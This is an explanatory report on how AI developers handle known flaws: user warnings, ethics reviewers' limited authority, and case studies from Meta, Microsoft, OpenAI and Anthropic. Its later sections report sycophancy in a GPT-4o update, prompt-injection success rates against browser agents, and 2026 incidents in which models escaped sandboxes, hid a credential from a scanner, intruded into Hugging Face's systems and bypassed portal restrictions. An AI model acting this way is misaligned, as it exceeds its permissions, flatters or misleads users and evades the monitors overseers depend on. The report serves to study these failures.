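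This drawback grows as models improve. If 10,000 people's first answers differed from a model's, and the model was right for 9,700 of them, then at the rates in the table, highlighting would stop 54 people from following wrong advice and about 1,360 from following correct advice. That could be worthwhile for drug doses, where one error can do more harm than 25 unnecessary searches, but it would not be for recipes.

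Distrust can be more selective. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, studied the everyday experience of 192 people and found that they responded to hallucinations by adjusting their trust to the situation, including how much was at stake, rather than distrusting chatbots altogether. These are people's own accounts, however, and people often describe themselves as more careful than they are. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people said they had used the linked sources for about two-thirds of answers but clicked on a link for only about one-third.

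### When do warnings help?

Warnings seem to work better when they direct people to a likely error. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment in which people became better at catching an AI system's errors, and at judging when to rely on it, after learning where it tended to fail. They improved in three kinds of task. A good model card contains the same kind of information, so a developer could probably help users more by moving the relevant sentence from the card to the screen where they work.

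Making answers easier to check also helps. Blanchard and colleagues found that people relied less on wrong answers when the system cited sources, but that explanations could make people rely more on both right and wrong answers. An explanation can make an answer feel complete without giving the user an independent way to test it.

For risky actions, a warning can briefly block the next step. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites computer security research in which such interruptions made people two to three times as likely to make an informed decision. This kind of warning could suit an agent about to send money or delete files. But if the agent asks for approval before every trivial step, users may learn to click without reading.

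AI errors can mislead people even after extensive training. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a randomized trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received ChatGPT advice with deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those who received error-free advice. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat, but a one-line notice about a model's limitations is unlikely to protect users better than the course did.

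### How much can a developer rely on a warning?

Of the 10,000 people imagined above, 300 receive wrong advice. At Bo and colleagues' rates, 168 of them would follow it without a warning and 132 would follow it with the reminder, a reduction of about a fifth. Halving the model's error rate would reduce the number to 84 without any warning. The reminder is also one of the more successful general warnings, and the researchers tested it on people who were seeing it for the first time.

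If a developer thinks a flaw makes a model too dangerous to release, it should therefore rarely count on a warning to make the release safe. It can test the warning before launch by showing it with the model's answers to some users and leaving it out for others. It should count both the wrong answers that users follow and the correct ones they reject, and repeat the test after several weeks of use. Until it has these results, the cautious assumption is that the warning does not reduce the harm.

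Some flaws also hurt people who never see the warning. If a hiring tool ranks older applicants unfairly, a notice can reach the recruiter but not the applicants. The applicants then depend on the recruiter to read it and know how to correct the ranking.

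## Can ethics reviewers stop a launch?

When a warning can't make a flawed product safe, someone inside the company has to get the product changed or held back. Ethics reviewers can rarely do this on their own authority. In most of the companies researchers have studied, reviewers advise, and a product manager or an executive decides. A product manager sets a team's priorities and is responsible for delivering its product on time.

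### Advice without a veto

Much of the early evidence comes from two interview studies. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed 25 people, most of them ethics workers at large technology and consulting companies. Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024), in *Minimum Viable Ethics*, interviewed 26 people in the United States who worked on AI ethics or had recently done so. Ethics workers in the first study mostly found product teams friendly and willing to help, but they still struggled to get their recommendations carried out.

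One reason is that review comes too late. Product teams often consulted reviewers after training a model, shortly before launch. A team that learns at the design stage that its data includes few older people can collect more data from them. If it learns this a week before launch, it can add a filter or a warning, or delay the launch. One reviewer told Ahlawat and colleagues that nearly all product teams left ethics to the very end, so the reviewer concentrated on fixes that were still possible then. Such fixes can be crude. At one company, staff introduced a list of blocked words before public demonstrations, and it broke other systems.

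Reviewers also lack a veto. A scientist who joined the ethics work on a major product was told that the launch was three months away and that "it doesn't matter what you find or what you think". The company had well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures. Reviewers had much more control over measuring faults than over fixing them, probably because measuring a fault requires little of the product team, while fixing it may take time or mean removing a feature.

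In one dispute over a generative AI product, the ethics team wanted to restrict certain sensitive requests and answers because people could misuse them. The product team saw the ability to handle these requests as a selling point and kept it, but accepted stricter limits elsewhere. Interviewees from different companies also said that some generative AI faults that made the news after release were limitations the companies had known about but had not made a priority to fix.

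Some reviewers think product managers should have the final say. One was frustrated that teams compromised on ethics to move faster, but accepted the arrangement because a model also has to benefit users and be affordable to run. That is a fair point, and OpenAI could make a similar case for letting its chief executive decide. But product managers usually see the benefits as revenue or user numbers and the harms as speculation, so the comparison favors the benefits from the start.

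Without formal power, reviewers depend on goodwill. One ethics worker interviewed by Ali and colleagues tried to find out who had the most influence on a team before presenting results. Another almost never used the words "fairness" or "ethics" and offered to help teams "make a better product". A reorganisation can end good relationships, and one intern had three bosses in three months. Access to products also depends on goodwill. A reviewer in the later study had to write software to collect a product's answers because the product team had not provided a way to test the version that customers would use.

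Companies judge their staff by launches and by figures such as revenue and monthly users. The intern's job was to look for proof that the company would lose more money by leaving its platform alone than by slowing down harmful activity, but he never saw evidence that concrete. Requiring such proof means that any uncertainty about harm counts in favour of launching. OpenAI has sometimes done the opposite for catastrophic risks, treating a model as dangerous because it could not rule the danger out.

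Objecting can be risky for the reviewer too. One man who had started a company's AI ethics work left because he feared finding a serious problem close to a launch and having to become a whistleblower without protection.

These interviews can't show how common such experiences are. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, and many declined, some because of confidentiality agreements. People with a grievance may have been more willing to talk, or more afraid to. In the same study, a director who did not work on ethics said he had never needed his company's fairness team, because launches were reviewed and such issues rarely surfaced. Academics had publicly criticised that company several times for racial bias in its algorithms.

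### Do product managers have the power?

In *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026) asked product managers about their role through 25 interviews and a survey of 303 people in product roles. The managers mostly thought they applied standards set by their leaders, although ethics workers and engineers tend to describe them as gatekeepers. One manager said he trusted that colleagues had already approved the tools he was using. Another complained that promotions depended on shipping products, so anyone who stopped a release was also holding up someone's career.

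Several people can therefore know about a concern without any of them feeling responsible for it. The engineer leaves it to the product manager, who assumes that the ethics specialists have dealt with it or that an executive will, but the executive may never hear of it.

In the survey, 77% of respondents said it was unclear what responsible use of generative AI looked like, and 37% said they lacked incentives. Easier precautions were more common than demanding ones. For example, 47% had taken steps to protect private data, but only 30% had tested for bias and 14% had done red teaming or similar tests.

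People whose organisations had a policy on generative AI had about 14 times the odds of having done red teaming as people whose organisations had none. The difference in likelihood is smaller. If 5 in 100 people without a policy do red teaming, for example, odds 14.4 times as high mean that about 43 in 100 people with a policy do, or nearly nine times as many. The policy may not be the cause, since a company that cares about safety will probably both write a policy and pay for testing.

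The survey also covered many people with little influence over a release. Fewer than half called themselves product managers, and respondents could qualify just by using a chatbot at work. Google funded the research, and all the answers are self-reported.

### Have reviewers gained influence since 2019?

In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 studies, published between 2019 and August 2025, of people who work on AI in companies. They found clear progress. In the earlier studies, many developers had never tested a system for fairness, and those who had often did so after a public scandal or because one colleague insisted. Since 2023, researchers have found more specialist jobs, established testing procedures and standard documentation. In some companies, good documentation now counts towards an employee's performance targets.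 One researcher interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they described a general shift towards taking AI ethics seriously.

The obstacles have persisted, though. More than 120 of the 161 studies mention that companies give this work lower priority than other AI development. A similar number found that even the people responsible for it often lack the training to do it well. Review teams are short of staff and usually have to work to the product team's schedule. Some researchers have proposed formal boards to review algorithms, but these remain rare and often lack clear authority.

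Companies have mostly improved how they find and record faults, but there has been much less change in who decides what to do about them. A company can hire specialists, test every product and file the results without any of this affecting the launch date.

Only two of the 161 studies were controlled experiments, while 106 used interviews. Researchers therefore know a great deal about what frustrates practitioners but very little about which reforms work. A large company could test design-stage review by randomly assigning half of its new products to it and the other half to the usual process, then comparing how many serious faults remain at launch. Microsoft reviews more than enough products to do this.

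Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft, and all nine had written studies of the kind they were reviewing. Their conclusions are unflattering to the industry, so their backgrounds are not a strong reason to doubt them. A bigger limitation is that most of the studies examined older kinds of AI, such as systems that score loan applicants. Deng and colleagues call for research inside companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, where schedules and internal politics may be quite different.

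### Does competition suppress ethics?

Frimpong (2026), in *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, proposes the term "ethics suppression" for cases in which a company keeps its ethical oversight in place but the oversight has little practical effect on decisions. Unlike ethics washing, in which a company adopts the language of ethics mainly to look responsible, ethics suppression can happen without anyone intending it. Frimpong argues that competition can cause it by shortening the time for review, giving priority to commercial goals and leaving ethics teams with only an advisory role. Spreading responsibility over many departments makes it even harder to stop a launch.

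This fits what practitioners report, but the study is a weak test of the theory. Frimpong worked alone from public documents about Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, and interviewed nobody. Frimpong chose the companies partly because they had documented controversies over AI governance, so it isn't surprising that all four had tensions. Microsoft had less visible conflict, but Frimpong still took it as evidence that mature governance does not remove the risk, so it is hard to see what a company could do that would count against the theory.

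Practitioners described the same shortage of time and authority as early as 2019, several years before ChatGPT set off the current race. Competition may have made the shortage worse. To find out, researchers could use internal records of what reviewers recommended to compare a company's launches when a rival was close behind with its launches when none was. Public documents seldom contain those recommendations, although leaks and lawsuits have revealed some.

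### Meta's chatbot rules

In August 2025, Reuters reported on an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages that set out what the company's chatbots could say. According to the story as carried by Global News, *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids*, the rules allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual" but forbade describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. The document stated that Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved it.

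Meta confirmed that the document was authentic. It said the examples were mistaken and contradicted its policies, and that it had removed them after Reuters asked. It also admitted that it had not consistently enforced its ban on such conversations.

The reviewers apparently approved the document, so a lack of authority doesn't explain this failure. Perhaps nobody senior read every example in such a long document, or perhaps they read the examples and found them acceptable. Senator Markey (2025) asked Meta how it had added and approved the examples, and whether its red team used the document. The second question matters because any test that relied on such rules would pass a romantic reply to a child.

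A court filing by New Mexico's attorney general provided more evidence about Meta in January 2026 by making staff emails and messages public. Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) reports that safety staff had warned that the company's AI companions were capable of sexual interactions. The messages include several objections from early 2024. Ravi Sinha, the head of child safety policy, wrote that he did not think it "advisable or defensible" to create romantic characters under 18 for adults. Antigone Davis, the global safety head, agreed that staff should push to block such characters. Nick Clegg, then head of global policy, called the approach to sexualised companions unwise.

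The attorney general alleges that Meta, "driven by Zuckerberg", rejected its safety staff's recommendations and declined to impose reasonable protections for children. But the documents cited in the filing include no messages by Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, and describe his views only at second hand. According to Reuters, they contain:

- a message from February 2024, in which an employee relayed that Zuckerberg wanted to block explicit conversations with at least younger teenagers, and to stop adults from using under-18 characters for romance
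- a summary of a meeting that month, according to which he wanted the rules to be less restrictive than staff had proposed
- a message from March 2024, in which an employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard for parental controls" but that the leaders of the generative AI group had refused, citing Zuckerberg's decision.

Meta replied that the state had cherry-picked documents to give a false impression. It pointed out that even these messages showed Zuckerberg ordering that explicit chatbots not be available to younger users. If the messages are accurate, the safety staff got much of what they wanted on adults' use of under-18 characters but lost on parental controls. The outcome left parents unable to switch the chatbots off.

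In January 2026, Meta removed teenagers' access to its AI companions until it had built a new version. New Mexico has since won a jury trial against the company, according to Bloomberg Law's *New Mexico AG Slams Meta’s Threat to Exit Over Age Verification* (2026).

### GPT-4 in India

OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to review new models for major risks before release. In 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on some Bing users in India before the board had reviewed it.

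The New York Times reported this in June 2024, after Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the tests. Microsoft first denied that the tests had used GPT-4. After investigating further, it said that Bing had run small tests with an early version of the model. It confirmed that the board had not reviewed the tests beforehand and said that the board had approved them later.

Other parts of the story rest on individual accounts. Kokotajlo said he had been told that the board learned of the tests from reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and that it then did nothing to stop a wider release. In *The Optimist*, a 2025 book about OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, the journalist Keach Hagey writes that independent directors learned of the missed review from an employee in a hallway, just after a six-hour board meeting in which nobody had mentioned it. OpenAI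 replied to the newspaper in general terms, saying it was proud of its record of providing capable and safe systems and believed in its scientific approach to risk.

Unlike most ethics reviewers, this board was meant to approve a model before anyone used it. But it could act only on releases it knew about, and Microsoft already had the model. A technical lock would have been harder to skip than a rule. For example, the companies could have blocked the model from answering outside users until the board recorded its approval.

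A similar accusation came up in May 2026, during the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk's lawyer claimed that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo, a later model, without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that an expert witness hired by Musk's side said a board should not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. The witness was answering on the assumption that the lawyer would prove his claim, so the testimony is not evidence for it.

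### One week to test GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. It was the first major launch after the company adopted its Preparedness Framework, and staff had about a week to run the tests for catastrophic risks. In July 2024, The Washington Post quoted unnamed employees who felt leaders had pressed them to hurry. One said the company had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe, and added, "We basically failed at the process."

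A member of the preparedness team told the newspaper that the week had been long enough to complete the tests, but acknowledged that the timing had been tight and said the company was rethinking its approach. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company "didn't cut corners" but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. She said it had tested the model extensively, inside and outside the company, and had initially held back some features to continue its safety work.

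In September 2024, the Wall Street Journal, also citing unnamed sources, reported that OpenAI's leaders had wanted to launch before Google's annual developer conference, which began the day after the launch. According to these sources, safety staff worked 20-hour days and had no time to double-check their results. The sources also said that a further analysis after the launch found that the model exceeded an internal standard for persuasion, the ability to change people's beliefs.

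OpenAI published GPT-4o's system card in August, almost three months after the launch. The company rated the model's persuasion risk as borderline medium, and its framework allowed the release of models rated medium. So there is no good evidence that longer testing would have stopped the launch. The model's best-known fault, excessive flattery, followed an update in April 2025, so testing in May 2024 would not have found it.

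The short schedule was still a serious weakness. If the testers had found a dangerous ability on the sixth day, they would have had one day to confirm it, persuade the leadership and cancel a public event. A fixed date puts pressure on everyone who might deliver bad news, even if nobody tells them to keep quiet. Competition seems to have shortened the review, which fits Frimpong's theory, but the evidence for that motive comes from anonymous sources.

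### What happened to teams that raised concerns?

Both of Google's ethical AI leads left after a dispute over research. Timnit Gebru left in December 2020, after managers objected to a paper she had co-written on the risks of large language models. Google said it had accepted her resignation, while she said it had fired her. In February 2021, Google dismissed Margaret Mitchell, who had led the work on model cards, saying she had moved confidential files outside its systems.

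Neither woman was blocking a product at the time, so these cases are not direct evidence about launches, but they may have discouraged other people from objecting. Many of the ethics workers Ali and colleagues interviewed mentioned Gebru as an example of the risk that people from marginalised backgrounds take in this field.

Microsoft eliminated its ethics and society team in March 2023, during wider layoffs. Platformer, a technology newsletter, reported that the team had already shrunk from about 30 people in 2020 to seven. Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI and said that it had increased the number of people working on responsible AI over the previous six years. The company therefore still had reviewers, but the eliminated team had helped designers apply the company's principles while planning products, when advice is easiest to act on.

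OpenAI dissolved two teams in 2024. The Superalignment team worked on keeping future AI under human control. When its co-leader Jan Leike resigned that May, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI said it was integrating the team's work into its wider research. Later that year it closed the AGI Readiness team, which studied the risks of AI with general human-level abilities. Rosie Campbell, a former member, testified at the Musk trial that staff could look for other jobs in the company, but that she saw none that would let her continue the work she wanted to do.

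Closing a review team reminds the remaining reviewers that they depend on the leaders whose plans they may have to oppose. It doesn't prove that the company has stopped caring about safety, since the company may move the work elsewhere.

### When do reviewers change a product?

Reviewers have the best chance when they can connect a concern to something the company already wants or fears. Ahlawat and colleagues found three arguments that often worked.

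| Argument | Why it persuades a product team | Which concerns it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The law requires a change | Breaking the law can mean lawsuits and a damaged reputation | Harms that no current or expected law covers |
| The change makes a better product | Fewer errors attract and keep customers | Faults that affect few users, or people who don't use the product |
| The change will end a crisis | The company is already under public pressure | Harms that have not yet attracted attention |

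Legal arguments were the most effective. One interviewee said a single lawyer who calls something a regulatory requirement can override any number of unhappy executives. A product manager who worked on fairness said that without near-term legal risk, a fix that clearly hurt the product had "virtually no way" of going ahead.

Deng and colleagues found that even a law that hasn't taken effect can persuade a company to hire reviewers and write policies. But the company may do only what it can show to an inspector. A rule that requires the company to record what it changed in response to an assessment, or why it changed nothing, is harder to satisfy with paperwork than one that requires only an assessment form.

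Making ethics review a compulsory step before release gives reviewers power even when there is no crisis. In the companies with the most established practices, products had to pass an ethics review as well as privacy, security and accessibility reviews. Named people approved each stage and could demand essential changes before release. Some ethics reviews were optional at first, and reviewers had to chase product teams to take part. These reviews became compulsory once senior leaders supported them.

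Even there, reviewers often agreed to postpone the slower fixes to a later version. This can be sensible for a minor fault, but it turns a reviewer's objection into a known limitation of the released product. The agreement should include a deadline for the fix and a consequence for missing it, such as switching off the affected feature. Otherwise the team may postpone the fix again.

Ethics workers described good experiences when they joined a project at the idea stage, because the team could still change direction without anyone having to admit a mistake. Sometimes the best advice was not to use AI for a feature at all, which is easier for a team to accept before it has spent six months building the feature.

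Reviewers also need someone senior to take their side, and managers need a reason to listen to them. In the survey by Smith and colleagues, respondents who reported clear incentives were more likely to have audited AI tools or tested them for bias. A company that promotes people for shipping could also give a manager credit for a justified delay, so that listening to a reviewer doesn't hurt the manager's chances of promotion.

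## When has a known problem delayed, narrowed or reversed a release?

Reviewers seldom have the power to stop a launch, but evidence of a problem sometimes changes a company's decision. Since 2025, OpenAI has rolled back an update to ChatGPT and paused training of its strongest models, and Anthropic has withheld a model that its own rules allowed it to sell. Both companies have also first released agents to only a small group because they could not fix a known weakness.

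### OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025

In spring 2025, about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, and its default model was GPT-4o. OpenAI regularly changed the model's personality through further training. This training uses several reward signals to score the model's answers for qualities such as accuracy and safety, and makes high-scoring answers more likely. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

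User ratings are useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) concluded that the new signal based on these ratings, together with several other changes, had weakened the main signal that held sycophancy back. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

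OpenAI put the update through four kinds of check before launch.

| Check | What it covered | Result for this update |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Maths, coding, chat, personality | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | No measurement of sycophancy |
| Hands-on testing by experienced staff | How the model felt in conversation | Some testers thought it was slightly off |
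| Trial with a small number of users | Ratings, preferences and usage | Favourable |

OpenAI said that only the safety tests could block a launch. It was also developing tests for hallucination and deception, but had used these more to track progress than to block a launch.

Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave, already discouraged it. OpenAI says testers of the update didn't explicitly mention sycophancy, and some were more worried about a change in tone and style. But in November 2025 The New York Times, citing employees, reported that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had found the update too eager to validate users and had discussed the problem on Slack. The flattery was a known limitation at launch if the newspaper's sources are right, but only a foreseeable one if OpenAI's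 account is correct.

A few experts felt uneasy about an OpenAI update that had scored well, and the company had to decide whether to hold it back. OpenAI launched the update because the people in the trial liked it, and later admitted that this was "the wrong call".

The trial was a weak check on this fault because, like the new training signal, it largely measured whether users approved. A model that has learned to please people will do well in such a trial. The testers judged the answers by a different standard, so their unease deserved more weight than their small number suggested.

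OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday, staff could see that the model was not behaving as intended. That night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions for every conversation, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collected some of the complaints. One user told ChatGPT that they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, and it replied that it was proud of them for speaking their truth. Another reported that, after an hour of conversation, the model insisted they were a divine messenger.

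OpenAI then promised to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality as reasons to block a launch. It also promised to describe known limitations even for small updates, and to let volunteers try some versions before launch.

The evidence on whether OpenAI kept these promises is incomplete. In July 2025, Georgetown Law noted that the company had neither published technical details of its fixes nor had them independently verified. OpenAI did start measuring sycophancy, however. About a week later, its system card for GPT-5 included a sycophancy test on which the new model scored 0.052, compared with 0.145 for GPT-4o (lower is better). In early measurements of real conversations, sycophancy had fallen by 69% among free users and 75% among paying ones. After users complained that GPT-5 was too formal, OpenAI made a small update to give it a warmer tone and said internal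 tests had found no rise in sycophancy.

OpenAI doesn't appear to have announced that it held back any launch over hallucination or personality. It may have fixed the problems in time, or judged none of them serious enough. Six months after promising to consider blocking launches over such problems, it released GPT-5.1 without having noticed the model's tendency to mention goblins.

### From Claude Mythos Preview to Claude Fable 5

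Anthropic knew much more about the danger of Claude Mythos Preview before it decided on a release. Early signs in training suggested the model would be unusually capable, and employees began using a first version on 24 February 2026. In tests, it found and worked out how to exploit previously unknown security flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Outside testers, including government organisations, also examined it for dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of human control.

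On 7 April, six weeks after its staff began using the model, Anthropic announced that it would not make the model generally available. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave access to a few partners that maintain important software, on the condition that they use the model only for cybersecurity. Anthropic was worried about what the model did well, as OpenAI had been with GPT-2 in 2019.

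Anthropic's safety framework did not require this restriction, according to a footnote in the system card. Under the framework, Anthropic assessed the risks from chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated research. It judged the risk of catastrophe to be low in each area, though it was less confident about automated research than it had been for any earlier model. The card covers cyberattacks, the reason Anthropic withheld the model, in a separate chapter.

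The argument for restricting access to a model depends on who gets it first. The skill that lets an attacker break into a browser also lets the browser's maker find and fix the flaw. But the maker has to write a repair, test it and get millions of people to install it, while an attacker can use a flaw immediately. A few weeks of exclusive access let makers start on repairs before attackers can use the model.

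The public got a model of the same class on 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement. Anthropic released a successor in two versions with identical weights. Claude Mythos 5 went to selected partners, and Claude Fable 5 went on general sale with extra safeguards. According to *Behold Mythos!*, classifiers check each request for links to cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation, which means copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. When they find one, Fable 5 either refuses or passes the request to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, and tells the user. Anthropic also keeps business customers' data for 30 days to help deal with malicious activity.

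The fallback is gentler than a refusal because a biology student with a harmless question still gets an answer. But the answer comes from the older model, even though the student chose one that costs about twice as much.

Many developers and researchers thought Anthropic had restricted Fable 5 too heavily. Most of their anger concerned the hidden safeguard against AI development, which the company replaced within two days. The policy analyst Dean W. Ball called secretly weakening the model's answers to researchers "shockingly hostile". DeepLearning.AI objected to the safeguard even when users are notified, because it hinders people who might build a competing product. It compared this to Microsoft forbidding developers to use Windows to write competing software.

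Others doubted the danger and suspected that Anthropic was using talk of safety to advertise its model's power. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) cites a report that some Anthropic investors wanted the chief executive, Dario Amodei, to tone down his warnings about AI, while another told Axios that the warnings were credible.

One can also reasonably argue that the release was too permissive. Fable 5 has all of Mythos 5's abilities, so anyone who gets past the safeguards can use those abilities. Anthropic acknowledged that the safeguards were imperfect and found it "difficult to say" whether people with undergraduate-level technical knowledge could use Mythos 5 to develop chemical or biological weapons. Nine weeks may have been long enough for the partners to fix the most dangerous flaws they found, but many organisations take months to install fixes.

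Selling a restricted version while partners used the full one was probably a fair compromise, and DeepLearning.AI also called it reasonable. The limit on AI development is harder to defend than the limits on cybersecurity and biology because it also protects Anthropic's business.

### Browser agents and prompt injection

A browser agent reads web pages, clicks and types for a user who is often logged in to email or a bank, so a successful prompt injection can do serious damage. Developers knew this before launch and had measured how often such attacks succeeded.

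OpenAI released its browser agent, Operator, in January 2025, and Anthropic released Claude for Chrome that August. Both companies published their measurements of the weakness, so customers could know about it from the first day.

| Product | Date | Attack success without safeguards | Attack success with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | January 2025 | 62% | 23% |
| Claude for Chrome | August 2025 | 23.6% | 11.2% |
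| Claude for Chrome with Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | Not given | About 1% |

Safeguards cut the attack success rate by roughly half or more, but a substantial risk remained in both products at launch. The rows come from different tests, so they don't show that Anthropic's agent was safer than OpenAI's. OpenAI also added a separate monitor to Operator, which caught 99% of 77 attempted attacks in a test.

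Both companies responded by limiting who could use their agents and what the agents could do. OpenAI began with American subscribers to its most expensive consumer plan, and Anthropic with 1,000 subscribers. Claude for Chrome asked for permission before risky actions such as making a purchase, and Anthropic blocked it from some kinds of website, including financial services. In one test before these protections were in place, Claude for Chrome had deleted a user's emails without asking.

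Anthropic opened Claude for Chrome to all subscribers on its most expensive consumer plan in November 2025 and to all paying customers in December. It acknowledged that a 1% attack success rate was still a meaningful risk. At that rate, about 100 of 10,000 agents reading the same malicious page would follow its instructions. Anthropic had not published a rate at which it would end the preview, so outsiders can't tell whether the lower attack success rate led to the wider release or Anthropic would have expanded access anyway.

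In October 2025, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Atlas, a browser with an agent for paying subscribers. A day later, its head of security, Dane Stuckey, called prompt injection "a frontier, unsolved security problem". In December, OpenAI strengthened Atlas's defenses after its own automated attacker found a new class of attack, and wrote that prompt injection was unlikely ever to be fully solved.

Outsiders found some of the weaknesses. In August 2025, Brave, which makes a competing browser, disclosed a prompt injection flaw in Comet, a browser the AI company Perplexity had launched the month before. In December, the research firm Gartner advised companies to block AI browsers for the time being.

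More recent figures depend heavily on the model and its protections. Without Anthropic's extra product safeguards, about a quarter of attackers succeeded within 15 attempts against Claude Haiku 5.5 when it was operating a computer. A small company that builds its own agent on a cheap model may therefore face a risk much higher than the figure of about 1%, unless it adds its own protections.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

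In 2026, OpenAI repeatedly slowed its work because of how models behaved inside the company. The first case involved a model that could work on one problem for a very long time and had disproved a famous conjecture in geometry. OpenAI gave a limited number of employees access to the model and monitored its actions.

The monitoring revealed failures that the tests before staff use had missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an experiment whose results the model was supposed to post only on Slack. The experiment's public instructions were to post on GitHub, so the model spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox, the isolated environment it worked in, and posted the results on GitHub. Earlier models had stopped when the sandbox blocked them. In another case, the model disguised a login credential to get it past a security scanner, and openly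 wrote that it was doing so.

OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It trained the model to remember instructions during long tasks and added a monitor that examines a whole series of actions, since each step can look harmless alone. When staff replayed some earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour. OpenAI then restored limited access, and by 20 July it had gone several weeks without seeing a serious attempt to get around the safeguards.

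OpenAI rated the incidents that the safeguards missed in the replays as low in severity, but it seems to have based the rating on what happened rather than what could have happened. In one incident, the model issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop, and it did no damage only because the command timed out.

The GitHub post also had effects that OpenAI couldn't undo. Staff closed it quickly, but other participants had already seen the method, and a series of later records cited it. This was harmless, but a secret or dangerous code could spread the same way.

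Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, praised OpenAI for pausing and describing the incidents in detail. But he argued that monitoring doesn't solve the underlying problem if a model will break its restrictions whenever doing so helps it finish a task. His objection is strong because a more capable model could have the same tendency and be better at avoiding the monitor.

#### August: the Hugging Face intrusion and Astra

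The next slowdown had two causes. In July, a research model broke into Hugging Face's systems during a security test. Immediately after the intrusion, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research systems wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then restored the work piece by piece. In its technical report on the incident, it admitted that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

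Astra was the other cause. On 6 August, OpenAI staff concluded that they could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. The next day, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced a pause in any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. Here the evidence came from tests, before anyone outside OpenAI had access to Astra and before it had done any known harm.

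On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. According to Fortune (2026), this was the first time OpenAI had paused parts of AI development in response to safety concerns, and the Preparedness Framework had committed it to pausing once a model reached the Critical threshold. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", although its post names the intrusion as one of the two developments that made the work more urgent.

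OpenAI estimated that monitoring under the new safeguards would add roughly 20% to the computing it monitors. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) described this as dedicating a fifth of a computing cluster to policing models, which is roughly accurate only if OpenAI monitors everything the cluster does. If it monitored half of the work, monitoring would add about 10% to the cluster's computing.

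OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and released Astra two days later, less than four weeks after the first warning. The company had not announced an earlier launch date, so it is hard to say how long the warning delayed the release.

#### September: an escape from a training environment

On 20 September, a research model was practising search tasks with a stored copy of the web. It found a gap in the filter meant to keep it off the internet and sent a question to an outside chatbot. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

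A month earlier, OpenAI had set a rule for alerts about likely violations of a critical security boundary. Staff were expected to pause the activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm. If the September alert fell under this rule, staff took about five times as long as it allowed.

OpenAI stopped the affected run and then decided to pause training, evaluation and tool use for all its most capable models. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that its safety case had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The model could in fact reach the internet, and although monitoring detected this, detection did little good while the model kept running.

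OpenAI's incident report links the pause to the escape of 20 September, but some news coverage gave the impression that it was a response to different incidents. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that OpenAI announced the pause hours after disclosing that its agents had acted unexpectedly on federal websites over the summer. For example, agents had used developer keys to reach government data, though they obtained only public information. In another case, an agent had bypassed restrictions on an Australian Medicare statistics portal in June, and the authorities learned of it only in September.

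The pause ended on 1 October, according to 日本時事新聞. By then OpenAI had added two independent layers of protection against internet access. It has also built a central "Control Room" that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The stop takes effect in the system that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher's program has no stop function. If the Control Room fails, the models stop.

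OpenAI will not resume training the model that escaped. It planned to start a new run with better alignment instead, giving up the work already put into that model. The company expects to have to pause again as AI develops.

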